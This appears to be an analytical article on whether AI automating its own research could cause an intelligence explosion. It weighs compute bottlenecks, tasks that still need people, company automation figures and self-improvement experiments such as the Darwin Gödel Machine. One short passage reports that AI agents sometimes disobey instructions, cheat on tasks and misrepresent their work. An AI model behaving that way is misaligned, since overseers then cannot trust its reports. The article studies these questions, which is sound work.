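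A trillionfold gain is about 40 doublings. If ability in the example means software efficiency, the loop with three-month turns would take ten years to reach that gain. The loop in which each turn is 10% shorter than the last would take less than 30 months, and a one-week minimum turn length would add less than two months. Whether turns shorten at all matters far more here than whether they can keep shortening forever. The example is optimistic about speed because it assumes that every turn doubles efficiency even as problems get harder.

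### When a measure goes to infinity

The same progress can look like a straight line on one scale and exponential growth on another, as with chess ratings and the odds of winning. Ord observes that the choice between such scales matters less for singular growth, because if ability goes to infinity on one at a certain date, it does so on the other too. This doesn't apply to a measure with a maximum, which can't go to infinity.

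In Hutter's example, a chess program's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, where 1 means perfect play. If its performance is instead measured as 1/(1 − score), it reaches 2 after six months, 10 when the score is 0.9, and 100 when less than four days remain. This measure becomes infinite at the end of the year, even though the program has only learned to play chess perfectly and can't do anything else.

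Some real measures of AI behave in the same way. The average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity if the system stops making them. Ord warns that this also applies to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Similarly, unlimited computing efficiency might not help AI much with tasks where no program can check the answer.

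General intelligence may have a maximum too. Hutter uses a mathematical definition based on how well a system achieves goals across a wide range of situations, with scores from 0 to 1. Nobody knows where people fall on that scale, though Hutter sees no good reason to think they are close to the top. Even near the top, small differences could matter a great deal, since a slight advantage may be enough to win a winner-take-all contest.

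## Whether computing power and data limit the loop

AI researchers could think as fast as their chips allowed, but they would still have to test their ideas by training models. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for experiments. A thousand human researchers can use a hundred chips each. If a million AI researchers replaced them, ten would have to share each chip, and most would spend their time waiting. Jones's equation leaves this problem out because research labour is its only input.

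Experiments already take most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only those chips, but notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress. The two uses compete, because a chip running a coding model can't train a test model at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

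AI systems doing research could plan experiments better and waste less compute. Sceptics reply that this saving runs out once every experiment is as informative as it can be. Each discovery would still take more experiments than the last, with the same number of chips to run them.

### How well labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi company that keeps hiring drivers without buying cars soon gains nothing from the extra drivers, so the elasticity between drivers and cars is close to 0. A household with both gas and electric heating can use more of one and less of the other, so the elasticity between them is high.

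Economists often describe this with a formula that takes a kind of average of the inputs. If compute and research labour have equal weights and both start at 1, then

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity.

Suppose research labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is ½ and output rises to (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(½ + ½ × 1/100), or just under 2. If the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour, and output rises to 10. The table shows output for larger increases in labour.

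| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour can't raise output above a fixed ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to a loop with fixed compute. With an elasticity above 1, the loop can keep accelerating if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. With an elasticity below 1, it can do so only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a human team of constant size would also make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

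At an elasticity of exactly 1, the outcome depends on the weight of labour relative to compute. If the two have equal weights, r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute's share of OpenAI's research costs as two-thirds. If that share is used as compute's weight, r has to be above 3, well above the article's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9.

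In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson quotes an argument from Epoch AI that uses an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even unlimited research labour could make progress only about six times as fast. Davidson reports that economists' other estimates imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times. A ceiling of 2 would rule out anything like an intelligence explosion through software alone, while a ceiling of 100 would hardly matter, because Forethought puts the theoretical limit on the speed of AI progress at about 100 times the recent pace.

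### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They estimate the elasticity from prices. A company that minimizes the cost of its research will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the elasticity measures the size of this response. Suppose researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute. If the company then uses four times as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, the elasticity is 0.5.

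Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research in two ways. The first treats labour and raw compute as the inputs to research and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace compute. The second replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the biggest training runs, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

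The answers differ because the largest training runs grew so much over the period. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. If a useful experiment stays the same size, this looks like companies replacing researchers with computing power. But if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, each one became more expensive even though computing power became cheaper. In that case, the companies paid the higher price instead of relying more on researchers, which suggests that researchers can't replace experiments.

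Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the first estimate, but the estimate changed completely. It also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They call the two figures qualitatively similar, although they are on opposite sides of the threshold. In practice the difference might be small, since an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights implies a ceiling of about 300.

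The second estimate has a more basic problem. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Whitfill and Wu needed to observe how the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run changed over time, but assuming a fixed ratio made that number constant. An inaccurate ratio would do little harm if the true one had also stayed constant. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

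Both estimates also come from a period when companies were replacing labour with compute. A software loop would need abundant labour to replace scarce compute instead. The formula assumes that substitution works equally well in both directions, but nothing in the data tests this. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, but it is still unclear whether experiments must grow this way.

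### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson argues that AI research will need less compute than these comparisons suggest. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The loop would therefore increase both of its inputs, labour and experiments. But Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms also make the largest training run more capable, so if experiments have to keep up with it, a company can't run more of them.

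A stronger reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones, and Chan and colleagues note that very small models already allow some predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, researchers who can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. But this raises the pace only once. To keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments.

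Davidson's evidence that they could comes from the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithms didn't improve more slowly. In a guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) replies that "small" experiments have become much larger too. A leading laboratory's small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more computing power than most independent researchers have. Such experiments may be large enough to reveal a promising idea without a full training run, but they still need a lot of computing power.

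Josephson's team also tested several past improvements on a model with 165 million weights. Three that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Earlier studies estimated a 10- to 50-fold gain in large models from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Multi-query attention, which reduces a model's memory use, attracted little notice in 2019 because its inventors tested it on small models, where memory wasn't a problem. Developers of large models later adopted it widely.

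DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with limited access to the best chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1. This shows that a company can do much more with a given amount of compute. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important improvements work best at large scale, so the example doesn't show that DeepSeek could have discovered them with small experiments alone.

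Davidson also thinks the low ceilings are implausible. With unlimited researchers, a company could improve every part of its code, choose experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. It could also look for gains that need few experiments, such as better tools around an existing model. Economists' estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best. Davidson doubts any ceiling below 10 and finds even 30 rather low, and therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

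This range depends on his assumption of equal weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a ceiling below 8 instead of 32. Davidson could respond by choosing a higher elasticity, but then the conclusion would rest mostly on his judgement about the maximum speed rather than on the formula.

At Davidson's values, compute matters less at the start than later. A hundredfold increase in labour raises output sixfold at an elasticity of 0.83 and tenfold at 1, while a millionfold increase raises it 24-fold and 1,000-fold respectively. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that the effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Anson Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks, but in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) he gives something similar about a 15% chance, which is within Davidson's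 range.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Davidson's point about the past decade assumes that the measured progress came from new discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that much of it came from using a few discoveries at ever larger scale.

A widely cited study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly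 overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes the team didn't test, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, up to 29 million weights. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023 gives the following gains:

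| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between network size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains depend on scale and together account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms so that gains add instead of multiplying. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

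A gain that depends on scale can look like continuing progress even when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a developer trains ever larger Transformers with a fixed design. They seem to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs of the same size, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they show no improvement when compared with slightly older Transformers.

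This kind of gain would stop if hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability is training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it further has no effect. The loop would then stall until someone provided more chips, however many researchers worked on the algorithms.

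Software research could still bring large gains on today's chips. Leading training runs are already enormous, so a new design as good as the Transformer could help immediately. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that modern Transformers would have been about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs even at the compute levels of 2017. But such designs are hard to find. The team identified only two large changes in eleven years whose benefits depended on scale, and an idea of this kind can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small test. Limited compute could therefore prevent researchers from recognising the most valuable ideas as well as from using them.

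Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for and found different improvements. The historical record can't show how many such improvements exist, because nobody has had a strong reason to search for them with millions of researchers.

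Ho considers the findings important but not decisive. The largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute at the scale to which the team applied the results, and the trend could change between those scales. Like existing estimates of r for AI, the study also covers only training, not the cost of running AI systems, which has been falling fast. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task, although cheaper hardware explains part of this.

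### Whether AI can supply its own data

Better data may explain much of the progress that better algorithms don't. Ho's best guess is that software improvements make training about ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. Over those years, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it written by other models.

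One way to use such data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the computing power needed for existing abilities, which could allow more AI systems to work as researchers. But it can't by itself improve the best model, because the larger model has to exist first.

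The supply of human-written text is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. Human experts can write extra examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills beyond human ability.

In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by training models on problems that a program can check, so a model can learn solutions that no person has written down. Chan and colleagues think AI research suits this method well, because AI agents can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Those tests still use compute, so having plenty of training problems doesn't remove the need for chips.

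Other fields give slower feedback. A biologist may have to wait for cells to grow before learning whether an idea was right, and the experiment may be expensive or its result noisy. AI could therefore become far better at AI research without improving as quickly at biology. Cunningham and colleagues show that this would not stop the loop, which needs only the abilities that improve AI. But slower progress in other fields would delay many of the benefits and dangers people associate with an intelligence explosion, at least until the narrower abilities carried over to other work.

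Researchers disagree about whether the loop would be more or less likely if most past progress came from data. Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that this could make a software intelligence explosion less likely. A few months later, Ho suggested that AI might drive an explosion by building better training problems, since data might depend less on the size of training runs than algorithms do. The answer depends on where the data comes from. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-off gain, while AI systems may be able to help design new training problems for much longer. If people have to supply each new set of problems, the loop can run only as fast as they supply them.

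### Waiting for more hardware

In reality, the supply of hardware is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the formula above, a ceiling on research output rises in proportion to compute, so a ceiling of 5.7 would become almost 19 after a year. But if useful experiments have to be as large as the largest training runs, more chips help only if developers enlarge those runs more slowly than the chip supply grows. Developers could run more experiments and train smaller final models, but the product would be less capable.

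Investors pay for most of this growth, so it won't be part of the loop until better AI earns the money to buy chips or helps to make them. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but the companies' budgets still depend mainly on investors' expectations. A company with much better AI could use its income to outbid other customers for existing chips, which could speed up its research before anyone built a new chip factory. Outbidding can't end an industry-wide shortage, though, because it leaves fewer chips for other companies.

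AI also helps to design chips, but a factory has to manufacture each new design, and the factories in VerWey's survey took almost two years to build on average. If software efficiency doubled every four and a half months, it would rise about 30-fold in that time. AI researchers could therefore make great progress in software before the first factory they helped to plan produced a chip.

New chips need data centres and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow economic growth, could restrict the supply of compute. Public opposition can also restrict it, and AI can speed up the design of data centres much more easily than it can overcome that opposition. Local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over the previous three years totalled about $85 billion.

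These delays limit how soon the hardware loop can speed up, but they don't determine whether it eventually will. If compute caps the software loop, AI progress could come in bursts, with rapid software gains followed by a wait for new factories and power stations.

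## The work that still needs people

More chips would not speed up AI research much if it had to wait for people. People play three roles in it today. They do tasks, such as writing code and restarting crashed training runs. They judge what is worth doing and whether it worked. They also supply money, machines and permission. Investors pay for data centres, and managers approve training runs and releases.

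People use "without human intervention" to mean the end of any of the three human roles, though only doing and judging are research labour. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people there still set research priorities, judge which ideas are promising, and make the final decisions about scaling up a system, halting work on it or releasing it. If AI took over setting priorities and judging ideas, it would be doing all the research, and progress could accelerate if r was above 1. People would still be involved in the loop, because they would decide on each deployment.

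Approval decisions take little labour but can take a lot of time. If one turn of the loop takes eight weeks of research and two weeks of review, the review is a fifth of the total time. If AI cuts the research to one week, the review is two-thirds. Requiring permission could therefore also be a way to slow the loop deliberately.

A self-sustaining loop can include people, as long as it doesn't need more and more of them. For example, the same thousand researchers could keep working in it every year.

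### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of it instantly. The remaining work still takes ten days, so the project goes ten times faster, and further improvements to the automated part can't speed it up any more. If AI could do 99 days' worth, the limit would be a hundred. In general, if people do a share h of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest s times as fast as they did, then

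speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can only partly run in parallel.

| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

The last tasks to be automated matter most because everything else has already become fast. Automating nine days of work shortens a 100-day project only to 91 days, but once earlier automation has cut the project to ten days, automating nine more shortens it to one.

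The same limits apply to a company with a fixed staff. Researchers who used to spend 10% of their time choosing experiments could spend all their time on that and direct ten times as much research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses this reasoning to predict "compounding acceleration" even if AI doesn't learn to choose research directions well, as long as people spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of work that consists of setting directions. The arithmetic supports only a limited speedup. If people do 5% of the work, research can go up to twenty times faster, but no faster until that share shrinks.

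AI systems can sometimes avoid a task they do badly. For example, a company with enough chips could run all ten possible experiments instead of relying on a good researcher to pick the most promising one. Other tasks may disappear. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research, gives the example of writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems might not need if they can communicate in other ways.

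But automation also creates work for people. Suppose an engineer spends four hours writing a change to a program and a colleague spends one hour reviewing it. If AI writes the change instantly, the same hours of work produce five times as many changes. If the review now takes two hours, because nobody on the team knows the code, they produce only two and a half times as many. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck there. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, which also takes time.

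### Automating the remainder fast enough

The limits of ten and a hundred hold only while people's share of the work stays fixed. A 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek links different fields of research with the wider economy. As Chan and colleagues summarise its result, AI could in principle set off an intelligence explosion despite hard-to-automate tasks if it automated both software and hardware research fast enough.

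Jones's equation can be used to estimate what "fast enough" means for software alone. Suppose AI does its part of the research instantly, so that a fixed staff achieves ten times as much when people's share of the work is 10% and a hundred times as much when it is 1%. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, researchers needed 78% more labour after each doubling of software efficiency to keep up their pace. A fixed staff could keep up that pace if people's share fell by 44% with each doubling, from 10% to 5.6% and then to 3.1%. Progress would accelerate if the share fell faster and slow down if it fell more slowly.

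The acceleration can't continue if some of the work always needs people. If 1% of the work always did, an acceleration that began when people's share was 10% would end within about four doublings, or a 16-fold gain in efficiency. Even a small remainder could therefore end the acceleration early, though research would by then be much faster than with people alone.

When a field is held back by the last tasks that need people, progress in other fields can help. For example, faster chips would shorten experiments even if people still chose every experiment. In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues described earlier, AI did all the software research but only 5% of the research in other fields, and growth still became singular within six years. Bottlenecks in most fields therefore need not prevent explosive growth, but the simulation does not cover the case where software research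 still needs people. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how strongly they would limit progress.

### How much of the work AI does now

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent. Anthropic's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

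The share of code that AI writes overstates its share of research work, because engineers also plan, test, review and discuss. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and AI did 90% of it instantly, the engineer would get through work only 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly guessed that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code. One reason is that AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

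The same problem affects Anthropic's other well-known figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code also did jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, so without AI the company might have lived with the errors.

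A more direct measure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, this rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The description is close to level 4 on the scale that Epoch AI uses to rate how far AI has automated each task:

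| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People do everything |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person fits them together |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves |
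| 5 | AI does the task with little or no human involvement |

The rise to 26% is remarkably fast, but its immediate effect is small because the remaining work limits the overall speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old speed, research would go only 1.35 times faster. That estimate excludes any help AI gives with the other 74%. The 26% figure also depends on how the company divides research into tasks and weights them. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and its list of tasks could be irrelevant if future AI systems do research in ways that don't resemble human work.

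OpenAI measures how long its agents run. In mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Neither ratio measures how much useful work the agents did. An agent may do in an hour what takes a person a day, or spend that hour on an approach that any experienced researcher would have abandoned.

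OpenAI's researchers also seem to be asking colleagues for less help. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to other channels run by people. Agents seem to have taken over much of this work.

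All these figures come from companies that benefit if investors and customers believe in their progress. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The companies publish many of the weaknesses themselves, but outsiders can check few of the numbers. The numbers also don't show how much faster AI is improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question.

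### Where AI systems still fail

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents still need a lot of direction. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI didn't measure how long the interventions lasted, so some may have been brief corrections and others an hour of work. It also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are common in research.

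AI models are uneven at debugging. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible, which would normally have taken two or three days. But GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite the safety document OpenAI published with the model in September 2026.

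When jobs crash, the engineer knows something is wrong and can test a repair by checking whether they run. Many research mistakes give no such signal. An experiment with a faulty comparison can run to the end and produce a plausible number, and no one will look for the fault until a researcher doubts that number.

AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, according to Chan and colleagues. Even infrequent failures can take a lot of human time to catch, because if an agent misreports one result in twenty and nobody knows which, a person has to check all twenty.

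Other AI systems can do some of the checking. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company ran the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so this is a useful gain, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

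### Whether AI can learn research judgement

Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. To measure progress on smaller decisions, it collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed several models only the work up to that point and asked each to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

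These moments favour the models because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had room to improve. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every research step fell into one of these two groups, a model that scored 64% on the first and 20% on the second would beat people more often than not only if more than two-thirds of their steps left room to improve. The improvement over five months is evidence that models are getting better at such choices, but they were probably still worse than Anthropic's researchers overall.

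Choosing the next step in an investigation is also much easier than choosing what to investigate. OpenAI found that very little of the text its agents wrote was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, since a decision that commits a team to months of work can fit in one sentence. But it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities.

Anthropic gives two reasons to think that this may not hold AI back for long. The first is that AI systems could acquire judgement in time, as they acquired the ability to explain jokes. The second is that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and Anthropic thinks most progress comes from incremental work in which researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

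Rare ideas can still account for much of the progress. In the study by Gundlach and colleagues described earlier, two changes produced most of the explained gains in training efficiency over eleven years. AI that did all the incremental work might therefore quickly use up the gains from existing ideas, then stall until a person had the next major idea. But the study left out most of the progress from better data and post-training, where incremental work may matter more. Anthropic acknowledges that more compute and data might not give AI the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

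Larger numbers of AI systems may not make up for weaker judgement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. A model that adds all research labour together implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model. The paper finds this implausible. Similarly, a company that made its AI systems a thousand times cheaper to run could run a thousand times as many for the same money, but their judgement would be no better.

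A large group could stumble on a great idea by trying many, but someone would have to recognise it, and running every idea at full scale would cost too much. Anthropic's comparisons suggest that AI systems are getting better at judging as well as cheaper, which would weaken this objection. Judgement will be less of a problem if it improves before the gains from cheap, competent labour run out.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected AI systems to develop gradually from assistants into autonomous developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than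 those at the companies. The sample is too small to represent the field, and the interviews took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported.

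## Experiments in which AI improves its own research tools

Small research loops already run for days without human intervention. An AI agent changes some code, a program scores the result, and the agent keeps the change if the score rises. These loops may not be self-reinforcing, because the agent can get better at the scored task, or build something that does the task better, without getting better at finding improvements.

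Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and sorted them by what the system improves:

| What improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in use, such as answers, memory or the agent's scaffold | 393 |
| The model's weights, through training on data or rewards that it generates | 340 |
| The evaluator, which decides what counts as better | 318 |
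| AI research itself | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The survey also sorts systems into three groups by how much people are involved. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal judges the changes, while people audit the results and control deployment. In the third, called a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers belong to the second group. The experiments below do too, because people chose each task and scorer and examined the results.

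### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI system that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The experiment started with one coding agent, built from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools for running commands and editing files.

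In each turn, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The model's weights, the test and the rule for picking agents stay fixed.

Over 80 turns, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit specific lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped on a test that the agent had not been developed on, as the agent from the SWE-bench run scored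 28.9% on Polyglot.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coder is also better at improving itself, since rewriting an agent is a coding task. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes and gains soon tapered off, which supports the assumption. However, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites evidence that a self-modifying agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. A successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore guides its search with a measure of whole family lines, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

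### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better programs. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and a scorer. Language models then propose changes to programs from a database, and the best correct versions go back into the database for the next round. AlphaEvolve has sped up parts of the training of the language models it uses. METR gives the example of faster GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips.

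These savings feed back to AlphaEvolve only weakly, because faster training doesn't make it better at searching unless the developers use the time they save to train a better model. People also work between runs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a team used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The search closed about half the gap in test error between a simple design and the best possible performance. The team typically ran a small search, investigated why results on unseen data lagged behind the search score, and then ran a larger one.

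AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a simpler loop called *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). An agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the predictions improve. It may not change the data or the scoring code, and a person writes its instructions.

Fortune (2026) reports that one run of 700 experiments over two days yielded 20 improvements. Together they cut a larger model's training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026).

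Some of the 20 changes could have been kept by luck. If every change were useless and the scores differed only by chance, the second score would have a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use this reasoning to calculate how many useless changes a loop would keep. For 700 attempts, it would keep about 6 (½ + ⅓ + … + 1/701), well below 20. The speedup on a larger model is even stronger evidence that the gains were real.

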